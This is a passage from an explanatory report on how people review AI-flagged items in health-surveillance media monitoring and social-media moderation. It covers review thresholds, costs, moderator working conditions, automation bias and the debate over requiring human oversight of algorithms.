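The operator also has to estimate the costs. Missing the first report of an outbreak could be a disaster, while missing the fiftieth may do no harm. The people harmed by a mistake are also often not the people who pay the reviewers, so an operator may be tempted to set F too low. A rough estimate can still be useful. If M might be anything from 250 to 1,000, the threshold for discarding an item is between 0.4% and 0.1%, and the exact value of M matters only for items in that range.

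Finally, the rule assumes that reviewers are always right. If they make mistakes, c must also include the average cost of those mistakes, so fewer items are worth reviewing.

### Which items come first when there are too few reviewers?

The three-way rule can send people more items than they have time to check. The service with 2,088 alerts a day needs 17.4 hours of checking a day. If its team has 14 hours, the team falls about 400 alerts behind every day and has to decide which ones to check first.

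The best item to review is the one where review saves the most compared with the operator's best option without it, which depends on whether the software can act by itself. The next table again uses c = 1, M = 500 and F = 50.

| Chance that the item is relevant | Saving from review if software can act | Saving from review if software can only flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 9% | 44 | 44 |
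| 50% | 24 | 249 |
| 90% | 4 | 449 |

If the software can act without a person, reviewing the item scored at 90% achieves little, because acting on it is usually right. Reviewers should start with items scored near 9%, where discarding and acting are about equally risky. If nothing happens to a flagged item until a person sees it, as in most aid agencies and health authorities, reviewers should start with the highest scores.

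Research on content moderation doesn't always apply to media monitoring. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained models on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on comments from news sites, about 2.5% of which were toxic. Having people review the comments with scores closest to 50% worked better than having them review those with the highest scores. But the researchers assumed that the software decided about every comment that nobody reviewed. Their method doesn't suit an agency whose software only flags items, because its reviewers would check the clips with the highest scores last.

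Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested ranking on a realistic mix of posts. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and on average 0.29% were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Many false alarms were rude tweets that did not attack a protected group. Newer models may do better, but even the labellers agreed only moderately with each other.

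The scores were still useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, where roughly one tweet in 22 was hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. A precision of under 5% is far too low for automatic removal, but a reviewer who checks this group will find about 16 times as many hateful tweets as one who checks the same number at random.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated review. They ranked tweets by hate score combined with the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes, so that moderators would see the fastest-spreading hate first. They assumed that each moderator checked 100 tweets an hour and that three checked each tweet. With the company's reported staff, review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets in six languages. Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many moderators as German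 for a similar reduction, partly because it had more tweets and partly because the software ranked them less well.

Delay matters too, because a harmful post does more damage as more people see it. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise platforms for using fixed thresholds to decide what goes to review. Fixed thresholds make borderline posts wait too long on busy days and leave reviewers with spare time on quiet days, when they could have checked posts that the software got wrong. Their algorithm compares the expected harm of leaving a post to the software with the delay that reviewing it would cause for other posts. In simulations, it did much better than methods that didn't account for the queue.

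A small team can get some of this benefit by raising its threshold when the queue is long. But queues grow during emergencies, and a health authority that raised its threshold for every subject during a cholera outbreak might miss the first reports of measles. It should probably set a separate threshold for each disease.

### Software that learns when to ask a person

The three-way rule treats every reviewer as equally good at every item. Learning to defer, a family of methods described in the survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024), drops that assumption. The developer collects past items with the software's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer. From these, the system learns which kinds of item the software and the person each tend to get right. For each new item, it estimates how much harm likely mistakes by either would do, and assigns the item to the one expected to do less.

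For example, suppose the software correctly classifies 70% of Acholi clips. The only reviewer on duty doesn't speak Acholi and, working from a machine translation, correctly classifies 60%. A system that relied only on the software's confidence scores would send clips to this reviewer and make the results worse. Training the system on the reviewer's record as well would prevent this and give the operator a reason to find an Acholi speaker.

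Developers can train the software first and the rule for sending items to a reviewer afterwards, or train both together. Training them together lets the software focus on the items that people find hard. It also fits the software to the reviewers whose answers it learned from, so it could become less effective if the staff change.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler method that predicts only the software's mistakes. A language model labelled each item, and could also answer that the evidence was insufficient or that the policy did not cover the case. A small statistical model then used these answers, the language model's stated confidence and the probability it gave each possible answer to estimate how likely the label was to be wrong. If that likelihood was too high, the item went to a person.

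On about 900 English test items labelled by GPT-4o mini, the new method sent 148 to review. A standard method, which uses only the gap in probability between the model's two most probable answers, sent 331. The published scores imply that the new method caught 105 of the model's 150 mistakes and the standard one caught 117, so about 71% of the items the new method sent to review were mistakes, compared with 35% for the standard method.

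Bachar and colleagues report that the expected cost fell from $132 to $38, but an operator would pay more than $38 because their formula subtracts the cost of each mistake that reviewers catch. They assumed that a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, or about 54 cents here, so the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The mistakes that got through bring the total to roughly $120, only slightly less than the $127 it would cost to review nothing. Reviews this expensive relative to mistakes save little. An operator with M = 500 would save far more and have far more items worth reviewing.

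The method was less reliable on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. It reduced costs for some of the nine language models, but for three of them it did no better than the standard method. It also needs labelled examples, which a team starting work in a new language may not have.

The benefit of human review in Hu's results depended heavily on the language model. When people took over the half of the items each model was least confident about, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the rest was 4.4%, compared with 13.6% on all items. OLMo-2-7B's fell only from 32% to 25%. OLMo's confidence scores were among the closest to true frequencies, but they were poor at picking out its mistakes. An operator who chose it for its calibration would pay for a lot of review that missed many of its errors.

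## How much labour does review take, and who does it?

Whether an item is worth reviewing depends partly on how much work the review takes, but few operators publish the hours their reviewers work. The closest figures come from health authorities, several of which have counted the articles their analysts screened and the outbreaks they found, mostly using Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), the WHO-led platform.

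### How EIOS works

WHO and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed EIOS, which collects articles from news sites, government websites, social media and older monitoring services. Keyword rules in many languages sort the articles by disease, symptom and other subjects. Each team saves its own combination of filters as a "board", a personalised news feed. One board might show everything from a few dozen trusted sources, while another might show every article that mentions cholera in West Africa. Analysts read the board, mark the articles that matter and share them with colleagues.

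More than 110 countries and about 30 organisations use EIOS, according to HT World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system* (2025). In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), a WHO official said that 44 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region use it, and that in some of them it now scans local radio as well.

EIOS leaves most of the sorting to its users, so analysts in dozens of countries may read and reject the same irrelevant article. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), an older Canadian service, had its own analysts do some of the sorting. *Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance* describes them working around the clock in nine languages.

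### South Korea: 99,945 items, 96 public notices

*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) counted what the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency found through its EIOS board between June and October 2023. Eight trained staff screened the board and some other sources every day. They recorded an item as a signal if it met the agency's criteria, such as an unusual disease or a cluster of deaths. They then checked each signal against other sources, sometimes writing to embassies or foreign health authorities. If a signal was confirmed and could threaten South Korea, they recorded it as an event.

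| Stage | Number | Items screened for each |
|---|---|---|
| Items on the board | 99,945 | |
| Signals | 2,844 | 35 |
| Events | 425 | 235 |
| Notices sent outside the agency | 96 | 1,041 |

Most of the 96 notices were entries in a weekly public report or travel advice. The agency shared another 35 events only among its own departments.

The board produced about 650 items a day, or just over 900 per weekday. Volume hardly changed from month to month, but the number of signals fell from 717 in June to 449 in October. So in ordinary times, reviewers spend about as long reading when there are fewer signals to find.

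The ratios are approximate. Only 313 of the 425 events came through the board and GPHIN, so the number of board items per event was probably higher than 235. The count also includes updates on outbreaks the agency already knew about. More than a quarter of the events were dengue fever, partly because Taiwan's government reported on its outbreak regularly.

The team found eight events an average of 20 days before WHO posted them on its sites. This helps a country that would otherwise have waited for WHO, although WHO may have known about some of the events before posting them. The team learned of seven other events from WHO's site, and did not count another five WHO postings as events.

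### Germany: 31 times the reading for one more signal

*Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Germany's Robert Koch Institute tested whether its analysts should screen more sources. Normally, one officer screened articles from 56 chosen sources each weekday morning. For two weeks in July 2023, an evaluator also screened a second board with more than 1,000 sources. The team reported 20 signals in that time.

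| | 56 sources | More than 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals on the board that day, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Articles per signal | 76 | 2,222 |

The longer list produced 31 times as many articles (the paper's summary gives 35 times) and one more signal. The other four signals came from restricted official channels that EIOS does not cover, so adding more news sources would not have helped.

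Signals also appeared on the longer list a median of half a day earlier. This gain looks less useful given that an officer read the board only once a day, and the median signal took two days to get from the board into a report, or one day without counting days off. An article that arrived at noon instead of midnight would still have waited until the next morning.

With only 20 signals, a difference of one could easily be chance. The 20 are the signals the team reported, so the figures omit any outbreak that neither board nor any other source picked up. The evaluator counted a signal as captured if any article on the board mentioned it, even if the officer on duty had overlooked it. The test therefore compares lists of sources and does not measure how carefully anyone read the articles.

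The Korean and German figures are hard to compare. A German signal had already passed verification and a meeting of the whole team, so it is closer to a Korean event than to a Korean signal. The Germans screened 76 articles for each signal, and the Koreans screened about 235 for each event. Korea's board also selected articles by subject as well as by source, and Martín-Sánchez and colleagues warn that boards built in different ways don't compare well.

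Short lists need maintenance. When the evaluator checked the 56 sources in December 2023, EIOS listed five as inactive, but another 16 that it had not marked as inactive had supplied no articles since at least July. An officer reading the board each morning would have had no reason to notice, since a source that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report. The evaluator also found seven sources on the longer list that were worth adding, which would mean far less extra reading than adding a thousand.

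### How many hours do the analysts work?

Neither evaluation recorded staff hours. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues used the number of articles as a stand-in for cost, but their test still allows a rough estimate of reading speed. If one evaluator got through 35,546 articles in ten eight-hour days, each article took about eight seconds on average, enough time to read a headline and perhaps a first line.

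Japan's infectious disease institute did record the hours spent on review. For the 2019 Rugby World Cup, three people using EIOS each worked three hours a day, a daily total of about nine person-hours. For the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, the institute watched more countries, yet each trainee on duty needed less than an hour a day (Kasamatsu, Ota and colleagues, 2021, *Enhanced event-based surveillance for imported diseases*).

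People outside the institute did much of the work. WHO's regional office screened EIOS first and emailed a list of signals with a risk assessment for each, and experts at BlueDot, a Canadian company, checked what its software had found. This saved the institute's staff time while they were busy with COVID-19, but nobody recorded how long the staff at WHO and BlueDot spent. The institute also had to wait for their emails and updates. None of the 140 events that the three sources produced in four weeks was serious enough for the daily report.

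The most complete record of working hours comes from an emergency response. Between 20 January and 7 March 2020, a team at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) worked 1,726 person-hours to build and run a system for tracking COVID-19 around the world, according to *Lessons Learned from CDC’s Global COVID-19 Early Warning and Response Surveillance System*. The team grew from one person to seven, and its weekly hours rose from 70 to 345. All the members had at least a master's degree, and they worked seven days a week.

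That system did more than monitor media, so its hours can't be converted into time per article, but they show how quickly an emergency can use up a small team's time. EIOS had the same problem when its volume rose tenfold early in the pandemic, according to WHO, which assigned more analysts and filtered COVID-19 separately so that other diseases would not be missed. WHO's analysts followed up 4,794 COVID-19 signals in two years. They still could not catch everything relevant, and struggled with translation and choosing keywords in many languages, according to Togami, Griffith and colleagues (2022), in *The World Health Organization’s public health intelligence activities*.

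### What did EIOS 2.0 change?

The Korean and German teams both used the first version of EIOS. Users moved to version 2.0 at the end of September 2025, and WHO formally launched it on 13 October, according to the November newsletter of EIOS (2025). Version 2.0 has a new multilingual interface and some AI features, and can handle more sources and users. More sources help in countries that EIOS covered poorly, but without better filtering they also give reviewers more to read, as the German test showed.

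Relevance scoring is meant to solve that problem. Before the launch, WHO planned to include a classifier it was developing with the Robert Koch Institute, and software that learns from what users across the platform open, mark and share. WHO expected the first release to focus on the interface and most of the advanced analysis to come in later releases. Neither project seems to have published how much reading time it saves.

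According to the September newsletter of EIOS (2025), WHO's African office built a browser extension that highlights articles on the EIOS page that are likely to be genuine alerts. The newsletter doesn't include error rates. Highlighting is a cautious choice, because analysts can still see the articles that the classifier labels irrelevant.

*EventEpi* (Abbood, Ullrich et al., 2020) trained classifiers at the Robert Koch Institute on 3,236 outbreak reports, 164 of which the institute's analysts had entered in their database. The best classifier had a recall of 82%, so using it to discard articles would have lost nearly one relevant report in five. Using it to put the likeliest articles first instead would have saved time in the morning and lost nothing, provided that somebody eventually read the whole list.

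Newer models do better, at least on an easy subject. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) compared how well people and software could decide whether news articles were really about the mpox epidemic. Every model's labels closely matched the final human labels, though the human coders' labels matched better still. Simple classifiers trained on labelled articles beat the generative language models, probably because articles about mpox use distinctive words. But 64% of the articles in that collection were relevant, whereas only about one article in 2,200 on the longer German board led to a signal. At that rate, even a very accurate classifier would raise many false alarms.

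### What does review cost?

An operator can estimate the cost of review for any period as follows:

cost = (items × time per item × hourly cost) + second checks + translation + training data + filter upkeep

The two German boards make a good example because they differ only in their sources. An hour of labour in Germany cost employers an average of €41.30 in 2023, according to the Federal Statistical Office. Epidemiologists probably cost more. The example allows 36 seconds to read each article, the pace Tonneau and colleagues assumed for moderators checking tweets. The remaining times are assumptions: half an hour to verify each signal, a 15-minute daily meeting of the six officers and their team leader, and two hours of filter upkeep. The articles are all in languages the officers can read, and no one is training a classifier.

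| Cost over two weeks | 56 sources | More than 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 11 hours, €470 | 355 hours, €14,680 |
| Verifying signals | 7.5 hours, €310 | 8 hours, €330 |
| Daily meeting | 17.5 hours, €720 | 17.5 hours, €720 |
| Filter upkeep | 2 hours, €80 | 2 hours, €80 |
| Total | €1,580 | €15,810 |

The extra signal therefore cost about €14,200. At eight seconds per article, it would have cost about €3,200. Either price might be reasonable for the first report of a new pandemic but far too high for the fortieth report of dengue. With the short list, the daily meeting costs more than the reading because seven people attend it, so faster reading would save little money.

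A cheap language model changes the second column most. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens (pieces of words), a model could read all 35,546 articles, at about 800 tokens each, for under $30. If it passes 5% of them to an officer, first reading falls to 18 hours, or about €730, and the total cost falls to about €1,900. The institute could then monitor a thousand sources for little more than the cost of 56. But the extra money would buy only the chance of one more signal, and the institute would gain nothing if the model discarded the article containing it.

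Language models can also cut the cost of translation. Paying a person to translate 100 articles, at half an hour each, would add about €2,070 to a team's bill, more than the total of the first column. Machine translation costs almost nothing by comparison, though someone who reads the language still has to check the passages a decision depends on. Grouping articles on the same outbreak would also save reading time, and WHO has been working on software that summarises such groups.

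Data entry is another candidate for automation. The German officers found EIOS helpful for detecting signals but of little use for recording and reporting them, and copying details into the daily report was time-consuming. Abbood and colleagues tried to automate this step in 2020. Their software identified the right disease in 88% of reports and the right country in 85%, but was much worse at finding the number of confirmed cases. Current models should do considerably better. In exploratory work, the Joint Research Centre found that AI could put together scattered outbreak reports faster than people, but the Centre considers human oversight essential before anyone uses such tools in practice (*AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*, 2026).

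Verification takes about as much work as before. A model can find the ministry's press release, but if there isn't one, somebody has to write to the ministry and wait for a reply. Upkeep may even take more work, since the operator now has to maintain a prompt and check what the model discards, as well as look for dead sources.

Abbood and colleagues got their training labels free, from a year of entries that analysts had made for other reasons. An operator without such records has to buy labels. In 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* magazine that OpenAI had agreed to pay the contractor Sama $12.50 an hour for people in Kenya to label descriptions of abuse and violence. Workers told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. At those rates, each label would have cost between 45 cents and $1.60, and 10,000 labels between $4,500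 and $16,000. The workers took home roughly $1.30 to $2 an hour.

### Who are the analysts?

People who monitor news for health authorities are mostly public employees with degrees. Méndez-Brito, Kerber and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the global public health intelligence landscape*, surveyed 132 teams in 2023. Of the teams that described their staff, 90% had someone trained in epidemiology and 84% had someone trained in medicine. Social scientists were the least common, which could be a weakness when the evidence is a rumour on a phone-in show, because judging a rumour takes knowledge of the people spreading it.

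Many teams are small. *Epidemic intelligence activities among national public and animal health agencies* (Dub, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 32 European agencies. Six had the equivalent of one full-time person for this work, and nine had more than ten. Fewer than half had a dedicated team, and most assessed signals by hand. The agencies answered in early 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, so some may have had more staff than usual.

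Small teams find it hard to cover nights and weekends. In Méndez-Brito and colleagues' survey, 79% of teams monitored events daily, but only 58% also did so at weekends and on holidays. WHO (2026) has set a goal that by 2030 every country will detect new health threats within 24 hours. A team that goes home on Friday evening cannot meet this goal unless somebody else is watching or its software can call an officer at home. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people on 40-hour contracts, before allowing for holidays and illness.

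Analysts of this kind choose their profession, know why they are reading and can usually discuss a doubtful report with colleagues. ACLED's researchers, who code reports of political violence, work in a similar way, though their subject is grimmer. Most people who review posts for social media companies have a very different job.

### What do outsourced moderators earn?

Large platforms have employed most of their moderators through contractors. In *The Trauma Floor* (2019), Casey Newton reported that moderators at the contractor Cognizant in Phoenix, Arizona, earned $28,800 a year reviewing Facebook posts, while the median Facebook employee earned about $240,000. Perrigo reported in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (2022) that some of Sama's Facebook moderators in Nairobi took home as little as $1.50 an hour.

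A moderator who is paid $1.50 an hour and reviews 100 posts an hour earns 1.5 cents per post. At the same pace, German labour costs 41 euro cents per post. The 1.5 cents understates what review costs a platform, because the client pays the contractor more than the moderator receives. Such low pay helps explain why platforms could afford to have people review millions of posts, and why higher wages or cheaper language models can quickly change that decision. Meta is already replacing much of its outsourced review with AI.

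Contracts also make the work insecure. Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop moderating content, and about 260 moderators in Nairobi stood to lose their jobs. Many had come from other African countries because of the languages they spoke, and some depended on the job for their right to stay in Kenya.

### Who speaks the language?

Facebook in Myanmar is the best-known case of a company with too few reviewers for a language. Steve Stecklow of Reuters reported in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) that in early 2015 only two people reviewing reports for the company spoke Burmese. By mid-2018 a contractor in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people reviewing reports from Myanmar, where Facebook had some 18 million users. By then the army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. UN investigators found that Facebook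 had been a useful tool for people spreading hatred and called its response slow and ineffective. Facebook admitted it had not done enough and raised the number of Burmese-speaking reviewers to about 100 by the end of 2018.

Reviewers mostly saw what users reported and what the software flagged, so adding more of them would not have solved everything. The software was poor at Burmese. Stecklow found that Facebook's translation tool had turned a post calling for the killing of Muslims into an English sentence about rainbows. A manager relying on the English would not have known that a Burmese speaker needed to check the post.

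The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. X's first report, in late 2023, listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German, 52 for French and 20 for Spanish. It covered 11 of the EU's 24 official languages, and the next report, in spring 2024, covered seven. These counts are hard to interpret because a person who speaks two languages may appear twice, English-speaking moderators may also handle posts from outside Europe, and a platform that relies more on software may need fewer people. A count of zero is easier to interpret, because it means nobody on the staff can read a post in its original language when a user appeals.

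Small languages are expensive to cover because reviewers spend most of their time waiting. If a language has 20 flagged posts a day and each takes 36 seconds to check, the work takes 12 minutes a day. Covering the language around the clock would still require at least five full-time reviewers, who would do 84 minutes of checking a week between them. A company will be tempted to use machine translation or leave weekend posts until Monday. Sharing reviewers between organisations would be better, as Japan did when it let WHO screen the news first, though a platform would have to protect its users' privacy.

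### What does violent material do to reviewers?

Analysts and moderators see different material, so research on one group does not simply carry over to the other. An analyst may be upset to read that 40 people have cholera, but such an article rarely includes video of people dying. Moderators may watch killings, child abuse and suicide all day, often with sound, and may have to keep watching until they can decide which rule a video breaks.

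Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed about 200 moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024). More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw distressing material more often tended to be worse off. Supportive colleagues seemed to help. The moderators volunteered and were surveyed only once, so the results cannot show how many were already distressed before they took the job. The survey may also miss people who had left because of the work.

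The figures from Kenya are much worse. Ian Kanyanya, who headed mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and Sama. He judged that 81% had severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in most cases at least a year after they had stopped the work, the Guardian reported in December 2024. Clinical assessments like these are stronger evidence than an online questionnaire. But the moderators had volunteered for them as part of a lawsuit, and there was no comparison group. Some had also fled wars before they came to Nairobi. The 81% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate among moderators in general, though only a very large bias could explain all of it.

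Journalists who check violent videos fall somewhere between news analysts and moderators. For *Witnessing images of extreme violence* (2014), Anthony Feinstein and colleagues surveyed 116 people who handled material from the public in three international newsrooms. Those who more often saw violent images had more symptoms of anxiety, depression and PTSD. Frequency mattered more than the number of hours spent on the images at a time. This study too shows only an association, but it suggests that a team checking footage of attacks should not give the same person a few violent clips every day.

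Reviewers who monitor radio for incitement probably face a risk closer to the journalists' than to a news analyst's. They hear threats against people they may know, sometimes against their own community. The shortage of reviewers who speak some languages makes this worse, because the only one who understands a dialect can't easily pass a distressing clip to someone else. Software can reduce exposure by showing a transcript first or muting a video until the reviewer needs the sound, but reviewers still have to play the clip when the transcript may be wrong.

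### The Kenyan court cases

In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a claim by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered more than 11,000 people. Most could expect about $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could receive more.

The Kenyan cases dealt more directly with who is responsible for outsourced moderators. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over pay, working conditions and his dismissal after an attempt to organise a union. In March 2023 more than 180 moderators sued over losing their jobs at Sama and said that Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, had refused to hire them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it neither employed the moderators nor operated in Kenya. The Court of Appeal rejected that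 argument in September 2024 and allowed both cases to go to trial, but it did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone or owed them money.

A third Kenyan case concerns people affected by posts on Facebook. Abrham Meareg, whose father was murdered in Ethiopia in 2021 after Facebook posts had identified and threatened him, sued Meta with others in December 2022. They want compensation for victims and more moderators for the region's languages. Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case. If the petitioners win, a court could order a company to hire reviewers for languages in which it had seen little financial reason to hire them.

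## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Reviewers can remove most false alarms, but they also make mistakes. They may accept a wrong suggestion because the software is usually right, or dismiss a relevant item because nearly everything before it was irrelevant. A tight quota makes both mistakes more likely.

In the earlier example, the service's software flags 2,088 clips a day, 90 of them relevant. If reviewers wrongly reject 20% of the relevant clips and wrongly accept 2% of the others, they pass on 72 relevant clips and about 40 irrelevant ones. This raises precision from 4.3% to 64%. But the reviewers also reject 18 relevant clips, more than the 10 the software missed, so recall falls from 90% for the software alone to 72% for the whole system.

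### Accepting the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong flag, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls an error of commission. It can also lead a reviewer to assume that a station is quiet because the software has flagged nothing from it, which is an error of omission.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission by asking 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious a series of mammograms looked. Each image appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from AI, and the researchers had made 12 of these ratings wrong on purpose.

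| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A VERDAD user similarly sees the model's category and explanation next to each clip. But mammograms are hard to interpret even for experts, whereas a user can often tell immediately from a clip whether somebody said "cholera". The bias is probably weaker when checking for a spoken word than when deciding whether a bitter joke is incitement.

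The effort a review requires also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 Americans checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct wrong figures engaged less and accepted more errors than those who only had to mark them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

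Copying emissions figures is a dull task with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to media review. But media reviewers probably also lean toward whichever answer takes less work. In Uganda, analysts had to translate each accepted clip word for word, which gave tired analysts a reason to reject clips. If moderators instead have to justify each disagreement with the software, they have a reason to agree with it.

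*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave unfamiliar tasks to paid online workers, who had little reason to try. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their normal job, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. The radiologists are an exception, and research cited in *Power Echoes* (2026) found that content moderators also rely too much on algorithmic suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An operator would therefore have to measure it in its own team.

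### Missing the rare relevant item

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

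The effect also occurs among professionals at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 old mammograms to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were spread out enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 images as a separate set, in which cancer was common, they missed 12%.

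The Ugandan analysts may have missed far less than the radiologists did, because playing a ten-second clip around a known keyword is easier than searching a picture for a tumour. Only about 4% of the analysts' matches were relevant, though, and there seems to be no published count of the relevant clips they rejected by mistake. An officer who skims thousands of headlines for one signal has a task more like the radiologists'.

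The effect also occurs with email. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock had volunteers handle 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks hidden in the emails were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 20%.

This complicates the choice of threshold. The service's lower threshold gave reviewers 90 relevant clips a day and the higher one gave them 70, but only 4.3% of the clips flagged at the lower threshold were relevant, compared with 12% at the higher one. If Wolfe's laboratory figures applied, reviewers would miss roughly 20% of the relevant clips at the lower threshold and 15% at the higher one. They would then find about 72 relevant clips a day at the lower threshold and 60 at the higher one, so the lower threshold's advantage would shrink from 20 clips a day to 12.

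### Deciding too fast

In a 2015 pilot study, Elizaveta Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read some abdominal scans at their normal pace and others at about twice that pace. The radiologists missed major findings in 10% of the scans they read at normal pace and 27% of those they read at the faster pace.

The study was small, and the radiologists had no software suggesting answers. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues reported in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022) that people with less time stayed closer to an AI's suggested answer, even when it was wrong. Moderators who must judge a post every half-minute or so work under a similar time limit, though a short post takes far less time to read than a scan.

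Reviewers cannot properly listen to a 30-second audio clip in ten seconds. If their quota is ten seconds per clip, they will read the transcript instead and miss the errors they could only catch by listening. An operator can detect this by comparing the time spent on each clip with its length.

### Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested whether combining people with AI helps. Their meta-analysis pooled the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores normally vary.

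People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended on which one that was:

| Better alone | Combination compared with the better one |
|---|---|
| People | Gain (g = 0.46) |
| AI | Loss (g = −0.54) |

One experiment used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

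Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance alone, so the negative figure comes from a small part of the evidence. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, and they warn that the agents may have misread some studies.

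In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A moderator who reads an English post alongside a language model's verdict does the same. If the model is better than the moderator at judging such posts, letting the moderator overrule it could make decisions worse.

Most radio monitoring works differently, because people judge only the few clips the software selects. The 2024 analysis excluded tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, and searching dozens of stations for discussion of cholera is close to being such a task. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

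### Does a required check make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. In his view, people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they defer to wrong advice and overrule good advice. He argues that the promise of oversight still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt algorithms they could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, they can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

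A security body could use the same defence for software that flags callers as possible extremists. It could answer every criticism by saying that an analyst checks each alert, even if the analyst has 20 seconds for each and approves nearly all of them.

Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it. He does not want agencies simply to remove the human overseers.

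People sometimes do catch the machine's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who answered a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given some cases the wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow the scores in those cases. Staff had heard from the caller and could look up records, which gave them information to check a score against. A reviewer who sees only a transcript and a machine's label has much less information to check the label against.

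Another reply is that people do more than correct errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be there to explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat someone with respect. A user who loses an account may want a person to hear the appeal even if software would decide it more accurately. They agree that adding a person does not by itself fix a bad system, and they want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do.

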